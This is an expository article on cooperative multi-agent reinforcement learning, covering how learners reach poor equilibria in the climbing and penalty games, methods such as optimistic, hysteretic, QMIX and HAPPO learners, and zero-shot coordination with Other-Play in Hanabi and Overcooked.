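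## Which equilibrium learning agents reach

Learning agents can settle on a poor equilibrium even in a payoff table with nine cells. They judge each action by the payoff it yields while their teammates are still exploring, and an action that is part of the team optimum may yield a low payoff until the other agents have learned their parts. Several learning rules correct for this. One is proven to make the team play an optimal joint policy almost all the time, but it requires every agent to see the full state.

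### Moving targets and shared rewards

The simplest way to train a team is to give each member a single-agent learning algorithm and let it treat its teammates as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, call such agents independent learners. In a game with one move, an independent learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a pays. After playing a and receiving reward r, it updates the estimate:

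Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one reward moves the estimate. This update is Q-learning for a game with a single state. A lone agent that keeps trying every action and gradually lowers α learns each action's true average reward.

As Garrido-Merchán points out, a team member can rely on this only while its teammates keep their policies fixed. If driver 2 keeps left nine times in ten, driver 1 learns that keeping left earns 0.9. If driver 2 then switches to the right, that estimate is badly wrong, and driver 1's own earlier behaviour may have prompted the switch.

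Exploration makes this worse, because an agent can't tell whether a teammate is exploring or has changed its policy. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, note that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ten agents that each explore 5 per cent of the time, this is about 40 per cent.

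An agent also can't tell from a shared reward whose action earned it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose ten agents each choose whether to add 1 to the team's reward, and each does so half the time. An agent's own choice changes the reward by 1, but its nine teammates' choices make the reward vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the agent needs many rounds to detect its own effect. Wolpert and Tumer, cited by Matignon and colleagues, want an agent's reward to agree with the team's goal and to be sensitive to the agent's own actions. A common payoff has the first property by definition, but often lacks the second.

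### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier designed a small game in which independent learners go wrong. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduces the game's payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The game has two pure equilibria, (a, a) with a payoff of 11 and (b, b) with a payoff of 7. The pair (c, c) has a payoff of 5 and is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 could raise it to 6 by switching to b.

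At the start of training neither agent knows anything, so each acts more or less at random. Against a partner that picks its three actions with equal probability, the average payoffs are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's action** | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.67 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67 |
| **Agent 2's action** | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67 | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67 |

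Both agents therefore learn to prefer c. If agent 1's partner divided its remaining play evenly between b and c, agent 1 would prefer a only if the partner played a at least about 65 per cent of the time. But the partner has learned to avoid a for the same reason.

In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, both agents chose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(a)/T). The temperature T falls during training, so early choices are nearly random and later ones nearly always pick the action with the highest estimate Q(a). The agents first settled on (c, c). Agent 2 then discovered that b yields 6 against c and switched to it. Agent 1 responded by switching to b as well, which raised the payoff to 7, and the agents kept playing (b, b).

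The action that misleads them, c, is not part of any pure equilibrium. Without c, a averages −9.5 against a random partner and b averages −11.5, so the same learners would move toward the payoff of 11.

In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is larger. Garrido-Merchán warns that noisy independent learners tend to select it even when another equilibrium pays more. In a common-payoff game of this size, however, the risk-dominant equilibrium cannot be the one that pays less. Deviating alone from either equilibrium leads to one of the same two outcomes, so each player loses more by deviating from the better equilibrium. A third action is needed to draw the learners away from the better equilibrium, as in the climbing game.

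Researchers still use the climbing game as a test. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) and *QSIM* (2026) both print its payoff matrix with agent 1's actions in reverse order, which moves the payoff of 11 to the bottom left corner. *QSIM* describes the action pairs with payoffs of 7 and 5 as local optima, but one agent can improve on the payoff of 5 by changing only its own action.

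### The penalty game and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier's other game has two equally good equilibria and a penalty k, which is zero or negative, for mixing them up.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, a and c each earn (10 + k)/3 on average and b earns 2/3, so the safe action b has the highest average payoff whenever k is below −8. At k = −100, a and c average −30 and b averages 0.67, and Claus and Boutilier report that convergence to (b, b) was virtually certain. The agents reached a payoff of 10 more often when k was closer to zero.

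The outcome also depends on how fast the agents stop exploring. Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learners on the same game with k = −100, for 3,000 rounds per trial and 1,000 trials per setting. When the exploration temperature fell by 10 per cent each round, the agents never found an optimal pair. They succeeded in 62 per cent of trials when it fell by 1 per cent and in 97 per cent when it fell by 0.3 per cent, but in only 73 per cent when it fell by 0.2 per cent. A designer would have to find the right schedule for each new game by trial and error.

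Claus and Boutilier expected agents to do better if they could see each other's actions. Their joint-action learners estimate the payoff of every pair of actions and count how often the partner has played each one. They then value their own action a as

Σ_b (share of rounds in which the partner played b) × Q(a, b)

A joint-action learner knows that (a, a) pays 11 in the climbing game, but it weights that payoff by how often its partner has played a. If the partner has played at random, the expected payoff of a is again −6.33. In a simple game that pays 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners.

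Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds of learner converge to a pure equilibrium if the learning rate falls at a suitable speed, the agents keep trying every action, and the share of exploratory moves shrinks to zero. The result does not imply that they are more likely to reach the better equilibrium. Convergence may also take a very long time, because the agents explore less and less and each switch along the way takes longer than the last.

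The extra knowledge helps once agents use it differently. Claus and Boutilier tried valuing each action by the best payoff it could give with a cooperative partner. Agents that used only this value did badly in the penalty game with k = −10, because a and c both have a best payoff of 10 and nothing led the agents to choose the same one. When the best payoff was weighted by the probability that the partner would play the matching action, the agents reached an optimal pair every time. An equal mix of the best payoff and the ordinary expected payoff was just as reliable, and the agents lost less payoff while learning.

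### Ignoring bad news

Independent learners can also be optimistic. In a method that Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, an agent assumes that its teammates will eventually do their part, and that any low reward was their mistake. In a one-move game it starts each estimate at the lowest possible reward and then only ever raises it:

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r)

In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates for a, b and c become 11, 7 and 6, and agent 2's become 11, 7 and 5. Both agents then choose a, regardless of how often they received a payoff of −30 while learning.

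This is not enough for the penalty game, where the estimates for a and c are both 10. Lauer and Riedmiller therefore add a rule that an agent changes its policy only when another action's estimate becomes strictly higher than its current action's. Suppose (a, a) is the first pair to yield 10. Because the payoff is common, both agents see that reward in the same round and switch to a. When (c, c) later yields 10 as well, the estimate for c only equals the estimate for a, so neither agent switches. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that their method finds an optimal joint policy in any common-payoff Markov game with deterministic rewards and transitions.

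The method fails when rewards are random, because it values each action by the highest reward that action has ever produced. In a variant of the climbing game, (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is still 7. An optimistic agent values b at 14, which is more than the 11 from (a, a), and chooses b. Matignon and colleagues found that optimistic learners reached the team optimum in 100 per cent of trials on the original game and in 7 per cent on this variant.

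Hysteretic learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise between ordinary and fully optimistic learning. It uses the learning rate α when a reward is above the current estimate and a smaller rate β when it is below. Each estimate then drifts towards the level at which α times the average excess of reward over the estimate equals β times the average shortfall. A lower ratio β/α makes the learner more optimistic. At 1 it is an ordinary learner, and at 0 it ignores every reward below its estimate. The table below shows where agent 1's estimates settle in the variant with the random (b, b) payoff, against a partner that plays at random.

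| β/α | a | b | c | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | c |
| 0.1 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 5.42 | a |
| 0.01 | 10.49 | 12.76 | 5.93 | b |

Agent 2 prefers the same action as agent 1 in every row. With too little optimism, both agents avoid a because of the penalties, and with too much, they prefer b because of the chance payoff of 14. Starting from random play, both agents prefer a only when β is between about 7 and 14 per cent of α.

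Lenient learners are optimistic early in training, when most of their teammates' moves are experiments, and become more realistic later. Each action has its own temperature, which falls every time the agent plays that action. As the temperature falls, the agent ignores bad rewards less often. Even mild lenience can change which action looks best. If agent 1 counts only the best of every three rewards from an action in the original climbing game, action a averages 6.63 against a random partner and action c averages 5.52. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learning out of their experiments because its parameters were too hard to tune.

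They did test a method that estimates how much of an action's success is luck. Recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value) records an action's average reward, its highest reward, and the frequency F of that highest reward. It scores the action as F × highest + (1 − F) × average. If the partner always plays the matching action, b in the random variant scores 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 7 = 10.5, below a's score of 11. The table shows how often each method reached the team optimum over 500 trials, after Matignon and colleagues tuned its exploration by hand.

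| | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, random (b, b) payoff | Climbing game, all payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Q-learning** | 97% | 16% | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Optimistic** | 100% | 100% | 7% | Not tested |
| **Hysteretic** | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| **Recursive FMQ** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ works only in games with a single state. The other methods can handle a sequence of states, and their results there follow a similar pattern. Matignon and colleagues tested them on Boutilier's game with a safe and a risky branch, this time with a penalty of 100 for failing to coordinate. Optimistic and hysteretic learners always found the best outcome when the safe payoff was 7. When the safe payoff was either 14 or 0 with equal probability, optimistic learners never found the best outcome and hysteretic learners found it 39 per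 cent of the time.

Optimism also hurts performance when there are real dangers. In another experiment, two predators chased a randomly moving prey around a grid of 100 cells and were penalised for colliding or for attacking without support. After 10,000 rounds of training, optimistic learners made about 25 captures per 1,000 steps and hysteretic learners about 40. In the last 1,000 test rounds, the optimistic learners received 6,109 penalties and the hysteretic ones 3,333. Ordinary Q-learners received the fewest, 2,325, but also made the fewest captures.

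Older experiments with optimistic learning used lookup tables, but the idea also works for neural networks trained by policy gradients. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) removes negative advantages from the update, so agents reinforce actions that did better than expected without penalising the rest. In a repeated climbing game, this version reached the optimum of 11, while the same algorithm without the change converged to a local optimum.

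### Holding policies still

Yongacoglu and colleagues deal with the moving target directly by making every agent hold still while the others learn. Their algorithm divides time into long exploration phases. It works as follows, with payoffs in place of the costs in the original:

1. Each agent starts a phase with a deterministic baseline policy and follows it throughout, apart from a small fixed probability of a random action at each step.
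2. During the phase each agent runs ordinary Q-learning. Its teammates' policies are fixed, so it faces a stationary problem, and in a long enough phase its estimates become accurate.
3. At the end of the phase it scores its baseline policy by adding up the policy's estimated values over all states.
4. It compares this score with its aspiration level, which is the best score from a certain number of recent phases minus a small tolerance.
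5. If the score meets the aspiration level, the agent keeps its policy when that policy is already a best response. Otherwise it usually moves to a best response, though with some probability it stays put. In either case, it instead picks a policy at random with a tiny probability γ.
6. If the score falls short, the agent picks a policy at random with a much larger probability κ.

Teammates share a payoff, so when the phases are long enough they are all satisfied or dissatisfied together. If a team at a poor equilibrium remembers a higher payoff, it keeps experimenting until it finds an optimal joint policy, which it then rarely leaves. The limited memory prevents a lucky overestimate from permanently setting a target that no policy can meet.

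For idealised agents that always know whether their joint policy is optimal, Yongacoglu and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of phases that the team spends at an optimum:

share ≥ 1 − Σγᵢ / (Σγᵢ + Πᵢ(κᵢ/Nᵢ))

Agent i has Nᵢ deterministic policies. Σγᵢ bounds the chance that some agent experiments and moves the team away from an optimum. The product is the chance that all the agents experiment at once and land on a particular optimal joint policy. With two agents, two states and two actions, each agent has four policies. If κ = 1 and γ = 0.001, the share is at least 97 per cent.

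The real algorithm approximates this behaviour. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the probability of playing an optimal joint policy eventually stays above 1 − ε, for any ε the designer chooses, under these conditions:

- Every agent sees the full state, though not its teammates' actions.
- The team can get from any state to any other with some sequence of joint actions.
- All agents start and end their phases at the same times.
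- The phases and the memory are long enough, and the tolerances and the probability of random actions are small enough.
- γ is small enough compared with κ.

The agents never settle permanently because they keep experimenting. In one variant, the designer fixes the aspiration level in advance, between the score of the optimal policies and the scores of all others. The agents then settle with probability one, but the designer must know roughly how well the team could do.

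In a simulation with two states, two agents and three suboptimal equilibria, the team played optimally in 24 to 65 per cent of phases when γ was 0.05, depending on the version of the algorithm, and in 91 to 98 per cent when γ was 0.001. Each phase took 5,000 to 10,000 moves. The method may scale badly, because a dissatisfied team finds the optimum by random search. With ten agents that have four policies each and a single optimal joint policy, the product in the bound is less than one in a million. For the bound to guarantee optimal play in 90 per cent of phases, a satisfied agent could experiment in only about one phase in a hundred million. The number of policies also grows exponentially with the number of states. Yongacoglu and colleagues leave to future work teams whose members see only part of the state.

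### Training together and acting separately

A designer who controls training can pool information that the agents will not have later. Many methods use a critic, a network that estimates how good an action is and so guides the policy gradient. A central critic takes all the agents' observations and actions as input during training, and the designer discards it afterwards.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that a central critic gives each agent the same expected gradient as an individual critic, even though a central critic can learn the climbing game's whole payoff table. Agent 1 controls only its own probabilities, so its gradient averages the critic's values over agent 2's actions. If agent 2 chooses uniformly at random, action a is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3 on average. An individual critic learns that average directly, while a central critic supplies 11,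 −30 or 0 depending on agent 2's action, so a single sample of the gradient is at least as noisy as with an individual critic. The proof assumes that both critics are accurate, and in practice a central critic can be easier to train. In 50 runs per method on the climbing game, agents with either kind of critic converged to (c, c), whereas a central controller that chose both actions always found (a, a).

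Although (c, c) is not an equilibrium, the agents probably stay there because softmax gradients nearly vanish for actions that an agent rarely plays. Agent 2 therefore has little chance to learn that b would give a payoff of 6.

A central critic does help with credit assignment. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the team's payoff and subtracts the average payoff the team would have received if an agent had redrawn its action and the others had kept theirs. Suppose agent 1 chooses uniformly at random and draws b while agent 2 plays a, and the team receives −30. Against a, agent 1's three actions average −6.33, so b gets a credit of −23.67. The subtraction reduces noise by removing the part of the reward that agent 1 could not affect, but it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so agents that start at random still learn to avoid a.

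### Splitting a team value into individual values

Q-learning for a whole team has to search a vast number of joint actions for the one with the highest value. Value factorisation avoids this search by building the team's value from one value per agent, so that if every agent picks its own best action, the result is the best joint action.

The simplest version adds the individual values together. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2018, allows any combination

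Q_team = f(Q₁(a₁), …, Qₙ(aₙ))

in which f never falls when one of the individual values rises. A mixing network computes f. Another network sets the mixing network's weights from the state, and keeps them non-negative to guarantee this property. The designer trains everything together on the shared reward, then discards the mixing network. Each agent keeps only its own Q-function, which depends on its own observations.

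The restriction means that an agent must rank its own actions in the same order whatever its teammates do. QMIX therefore cannot represent the climbing game's table. If Q₁(a) is at least Q₁(b), then (a, b) must have at least as high a value as (b, b), but their payoffs are −30 and 7. If Q₁(b) is at least Q₁(a), then (b, a) must have at least as high a value as (a, a), but their payoffs are −30 and 11. QMIX cannot represent the two drivers' table either, because the better side for each driver depends on what the other does.

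A wrong table does little harm if its largest entry is in the right place, but QMIX can misplace that entry too. Suppose two agents have three actions each and earn 5 if both play a, −10 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. If the agents explore at random and QMIX minimises its squared error, the table on the right is the closest one it can represent.

| Joint actions | True payoff | Best fit for QMIX |
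|---|---|---|
| Both play a | 5 | −7 |
| Exactly one plays a (four cells) | −10 | −7 |
| Neither plays a (four cells) | 0 | 0 |

The total squared error is 180. The closest table that ranks a first for both agents has 5 for (a, a) and −5 everywhere else, with an error of 200. QMIX therefore minimises its training error by ranking a last, and the agents earn 0 instead of 5. If the payoff for (a, a) were 8 instead of 5, ranking a first would give the smaller error. Later methods give more weight to promising joint actions or drop the restriction, but this makes the training problem harder.

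Factorisation has a greater advantage over learning the full table when teams are larger. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a version of the climbing game for n agents with three actions each. The team earns n if all play a, 0 if only some do, and n/2 if none do. A network that learned a separate value for every joint action had too many values to learn in the available time. The factored networks ranked the inferior joint actions correctly. Agents in larger teams also have more reason to avoid a. If teammates act at random, either of the other actions earns 2ⁿ⁻² times as much as a on average, a ratio of 1 for two agents and 16 for six.

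### Updating one agent at a time

Kuba and colleagues keep simultaneous updates from interfering by updating the agents in sequence, so that each one takes into account the changes already made in the same round. Their method rests on an identity for advantages. The advantage of a joint action equals the first agent's advantage, plus the second agent's given what the first one does, and so on:

A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

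The identity holds for any order of the agents and, unlike QMIX's mixing rule, does not restrict the payoff table. If each agent in turn makes its own term positive on average, the sum is positive.

In the exact version, each agent chooses the new policy that maximises its expected advantage minus a penalty C × D. D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the agent's old and new policies across all states. The constant C is 4γM/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest absolute advantage. An agent can always keep its old policy, which makes both terms zero, so the common payoff never falls. Kuba and colleagues prove that if the agents update in a random order and every order has positive probability, any joint policy that the sequence or a subsequence converges to is a Nash equilibrium.

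The guarantee covers a common-payoff Markov game in which every agent sees the state, has its own unrestricted policy and knows its advantages exactly. Even then, it does not ensure that the agents reach the best equilibrium. Suppose both agents in the climbing game start at random and take turns making full best responses. If agent 1 goes first, it plays c, agent 2 responds with b, and agent 1 then switches to b. If agent 2 goes first, both agents play c, then agent 2 switches to b and agent 1 follows. Either way, they end with a payoff of 7, like Claus and Boutilier's learners.

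The practical algorithms still update agents one at a time but drop most of the rest of the exact algorithm, because its penalty coefficient C is usually so large that the policies would hardly change. HATRPO (heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation) replaces the penalty with a limit on the average divergence and approximates both the limit and the objective near the current policy. HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation) instead removes the incentive to change the probability of an action by more than a fixed percentage. Both use neural networks and estimate advantages from samples, so the payoff can fall from one round to the next and the equilibrium theorem no longer applies.

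### Teams of language models

Researchers now train language models as teams. MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimisation), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, fine-tunes several models on a shared reward for writing and coding tasks. Each model writes its own part of a joint answer. The team produces a group of joint answers to the same task, and a reward function scores each one as a whole. The advantage of a joint answer is its score minus the group's average, and every model uses the same advantage to update its weights.

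For example, suppose four joint answers score 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. Their advantages are −0.4, 0, 0 and 0.4. Training reinforces what both models wrote in the answer that scored 1.0, even if one wrote a weak part and the other compensated for it. These errors average out over many tasks, as they do for the ten agents who each add 1 to a team reward, but the averaging takes longer in larger teams.

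Subtracting the group's average reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update. If two models learned the climbing game this way, with one action per answer, each model's updates would still depend on its actions' average payoffs alongside the other model's current behaviour. Starting from random choices, both would therefore shift towards c. Language models start with habits from pretraining, which affect the equilibrium they reach. For example, if agent 2 already chose action a 80 per cent of the time and b and c 10 per cent each, a would earn agent 1 an average of 5.8 and c only 1.1, and learning would lead the pair towards the payoff of 11.

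## Agents trained separately and then paired

So far, every agent has played with the teammates it trained with, but cars from different manufacturers have to share a road without having trained together. Two teams can each reach a team optimum, yet a new pair made up of one member from each team can still fail. A Nash equilibrium is a property of a whole joint policy, so one agent's policy from one equilibrium may do badly when paired with another agent's policy from a different equilibrium. Researchers call the problem of designing agents for such pairings zero-shot coordination, because the agents get no practice together.

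### Two perfect codes

Suppose agent 1 sees how a coin landed and sends agent 2 one of two symbols, X or O. Agent 2 then names a side, and the team earns 1 if agent 2 is right.

| | Agent 2 reads X as heads, O as tails | Agent 2 reads X as tails, O as heads |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 sends X for heads, O for tails** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 sends X for tails, O for heads** | 0 | 1 |

Both codes are team optima, so agents trained together score 1 if they learn either one. If agent 1 learned one code and agent 2 learned the other in a separate run, every guess is wrong and they score 0. Each code is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that work only if all the agents use the same one. If runs settle on each code equally often, agents from separate runs average 0.5. With m symbols for m equally likely facts, two perfect codes chosen at random agree on one fact on average,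 so the expected score falls to 1/m.

This problem doesn't arise in chess because all optimal policies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Self-play, in which agents train with copies of themselves, can therefore produce a strong chess player no matter who its opponent will be.

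Cross-play tests agents from separate training runs with one another. If J is the expected common payoff, then for two joint policies π and ρ

cross-play score = ½[J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

The formula averages over both ways of forming a mixed pair because the two agents may have different roles. The gap between a method's self-play and cross-play scores measures how much its agents depend on having trained together.

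### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask what learning rule independent designers should agree on if they cannot coordinate their agents' policies in advance. In their main example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they receive a reward of 1.0 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they receive nothing.

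A team trained by self-play settles on one of the nine equivalent levers and earns a reward of 1.0. Agents from two such teams have only a one in nine chance of favouring the same lever, so their expected reward is about 0.11. If both instead choose the remaining lever, they earn 0.9 every time.

Choosing the odd lever together is a Nash equilibrium, since either agent would get nothing by deviating alone, but it is not a team optimum, so a team trained together would be right to avoid it. For agents trained separately, it is the only one of the ten pure equilibria they can single out from the rules of the game, and it would be worth choosing even if its payoff were only 0.12.

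This argument assumes that the designers have no shared names for the levers. If the levers had numbers on them, both agents might reasonably pick number 1.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' learning rule, Other-Play, finds the odd lever by training each agent with partners that use different labels. A relabelling φ of the states, actions and observations is a symmetry if it leaves all the probabilities and rewards in the game unchanged. For rewards and transitions, this means

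R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a) and T(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a)

In the lever game, each of the 362,880 ways of rearranging the nine levers with equal payoffs is a symmetry that leaves the odd lever in place. These symmetries rename the agents' observations and actions, whereas those that Emmons and colleagues use for shared policies swap the agents.

Let φ(π₂) be agent 2's policy after relabelling. Other-Play maximises the average payoff over all symmetries:

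J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a random symmetry for each agent independently.
2. Each agent sees its observations under its own relabelling, and the simulator translates its actions accordingly.
3. The agents receive the common reward and update their policies with any ordinary learning algorithm.

Relabelling both agents gives the same average as relabelling only agent 2, because applying one symmetry to the whole team changes nothing.

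If both agents' policies are to pull lever 3, their choices match one time in nine after relabelling, for a J_OP of 0.11. Relabelling never moves the odd lever, so choosing it gives 0.9. In an experiment with 30 random seeds, Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents coordinated on the odd lever in training and in cross-play with new partners, whereas the self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed in cross-play.

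Other-Play can still have poor local optima. In the lever game, always choosing among the nine equal levers is one of them.

The best Other-Play policy may also score lower than a team trained together. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, analyse a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off for free, show Bob the animal, which reduces the payoff by 3, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob can guess, for a payoff of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for a payoff of 1. A team trained together uses the light as a code and scores 10. Agents from teams that learned opposite codes score −10 when paired, so random pairings from a population split evenly between the codes average 0. Other-Play agents show the animal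 and score 7 with any Other-Play partner.

In the coin game, no such alternative exists, and the best possible J_OP is 0.5. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by letting agents see what their partner is attending to, so that two agents trained separately can settle on the same card.

### When Other-Play's solutions clash

Hu and colleagues argue that Other-Play is an equilibrium between designers, meaning that if one uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too. Treutlein and colleagues point out that this argument assumes Other-Play has a single best policy. They give a counterexample with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents earn 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose.

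The agents can't tell the levers apart, so they have to choose at random in the first round, which earns 0 on average. If they match, they can use this shared history to coordinate. Both can repeat their choice, or both can switch, and either plan earns 1 in the second round. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Both plans have an expected total of 0.5 and are optimal for Other-Play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they mismatch in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and the expected total is −0.5. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, separate training runs produced the two plans equally often, so the expected cross-play score is 0.

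Treutlein and colleagues make the problem precise with a label-free coordination game, whose players are the designers:

1. Each designer receives a copy of the same Dec-POMDP with randomly chosen labels.
2. Each applies a learning algorithm, which turns the copy into a joint policy, possibly at random.
3. A new team takes one agent from each designer's joint policy and plays the original game.
4. All the designers receive the team's payoff.

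The aim is to find the best algorithm to recommend to every designer. Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play solves this problem if the designers add a tie-breaking function that ranks Other-Play's optimal policies in the same order under any labels. If every designer uses this combined method, their choices also form a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game, and the expected payoff equals the highest possible J_OP.

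In practice, each designer trains up to 32 policies and records how they play. The designer then replaces the labels in each record with numbers in order of appearance, feeds the record to a neural network with fixed random weights, and chooses the policy whose records give the highest average output. In the experiments, this brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical optimum.

Treutlein and colleagues are dissatisfied with their own solution because it uses a network with random weights, which is itself an arbitrary convention of the kind zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without. They suggest that designers should be allowed to share only high-level ideas, not seeds, parameters or code, but they cannot yet formally distinguish high-level ideas from implementation details.

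### Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a card game in which two to five players try to build five coloured stacks in order. As *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) explains, players see everyone's cards except their own. They can use a limited supply of hints to tell a teammate which of that teammate's cards have a particular colour or number. Each correctly placed card scores a point, up to 25.

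Self-play agents turn hints into private codes. Hu and colleagues examined one pair in which an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play prevents such codes by shuffling the five colours separately for each agent. It cannot prevent a code that treats all colours alike, and Hu and colleagues found an agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

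| Two-player Hanabi | Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2020 | Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| | With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| | With an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| | With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Forkel and colleagues, 2025 | Low entropy bonus (0.01) | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| | High entropy bonus (0.05) | 24.48 | 24.45 |

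The two studies are not directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues paired agents with different network designs, while Forkel and colleagues' scores are for agents that differ only in their random seed. Still, Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the gap without using any symmetries. The previous best cross-play score, 24.30, came from a variant of off-belief learning, in which an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a random policy had chosen them. Raising the bonus has an even larger effect in bigger teams. With four players, agents trained with the low bonus scored 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play, while those trained with the high bonus scored 24.34 and 24.10.

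Many algorithms include a small bonus to encourage exploration. The bonus is α times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is highest when the agent chooses uniformly at random. Forkel and colleagues prove that above some finite value of α, exact gradient learning with tabular softmax policies reaches the same joint policy from every starting point, and that every symmetry of the game leaves this joint policy unchanged.

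In a game with one move, this follows from concavity. Entropy is strictly concave, so a large enough bonus makes the whole objective strictly concave and leaves only one optimum. If that optimum favoured one of two symmetric options, relabelling would produce a second optimum, which is impossible. Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with the following game:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
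| **b** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **c** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained by self-play learn to play (a, a) or (b, b) and earn 2, but agents that learned opposite conventions earn −2 when paired. At α = 1.2, both agents learn to play a and b with probability 0.28 each and c with probability 0.44. After training, the designer makes each agent always take its most likely action, which is c, so every pair earns 1.

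A high bonus can also prevent agents from learning plans that need precision. If showing the animal in the cat-and-dog game lowers the payoff by 8 instead of 3, the best policy that needs no convention is still to show it, for a payoff of 2. But with a bonus large enough to rule out codes, Alice can't rely on Bob to guess correctly after she shows it, so she ends the game for a payoff of 1. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap only by raising the bonus so high that the agents could hardly learn.

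Real designers would also write different code, so testing across random seeds might make a method look better than it is. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 variants of the network and training details. They discarded 11 variants that did poorly even in self-play. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, which supports the usual test across seeds, at least for Other-Play in this game.

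### Overcooked

Cross-play can also fail when the agents' conventions do not conflict. In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that agents often failed because an unfamiliar partner led them into situations they had never met in training. They collected states that mixed pairs had reached and trained new self-play agents starting from those states.

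| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores rose sharply in the three kitchens that had a large gap between self-play and cross-play, even though no agent trained with a partner from another run. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests state coverage, although a gap of 71 remains in Coordination Ring. Independent designers could not use this procedure because it requires access to one another's agents.

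Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens where agents do need to communicate. In one kitchen, only one cook can see the recipe, and pressing a button shows it to the other but incurs a penalty. Self-play agents scored 154 with their training partners and −55 in cross-play. Other-Play agents scored 122 and 4. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of learning, scored 64 and 46. In cross-play, no method came close to the score that a team trained together could reach.

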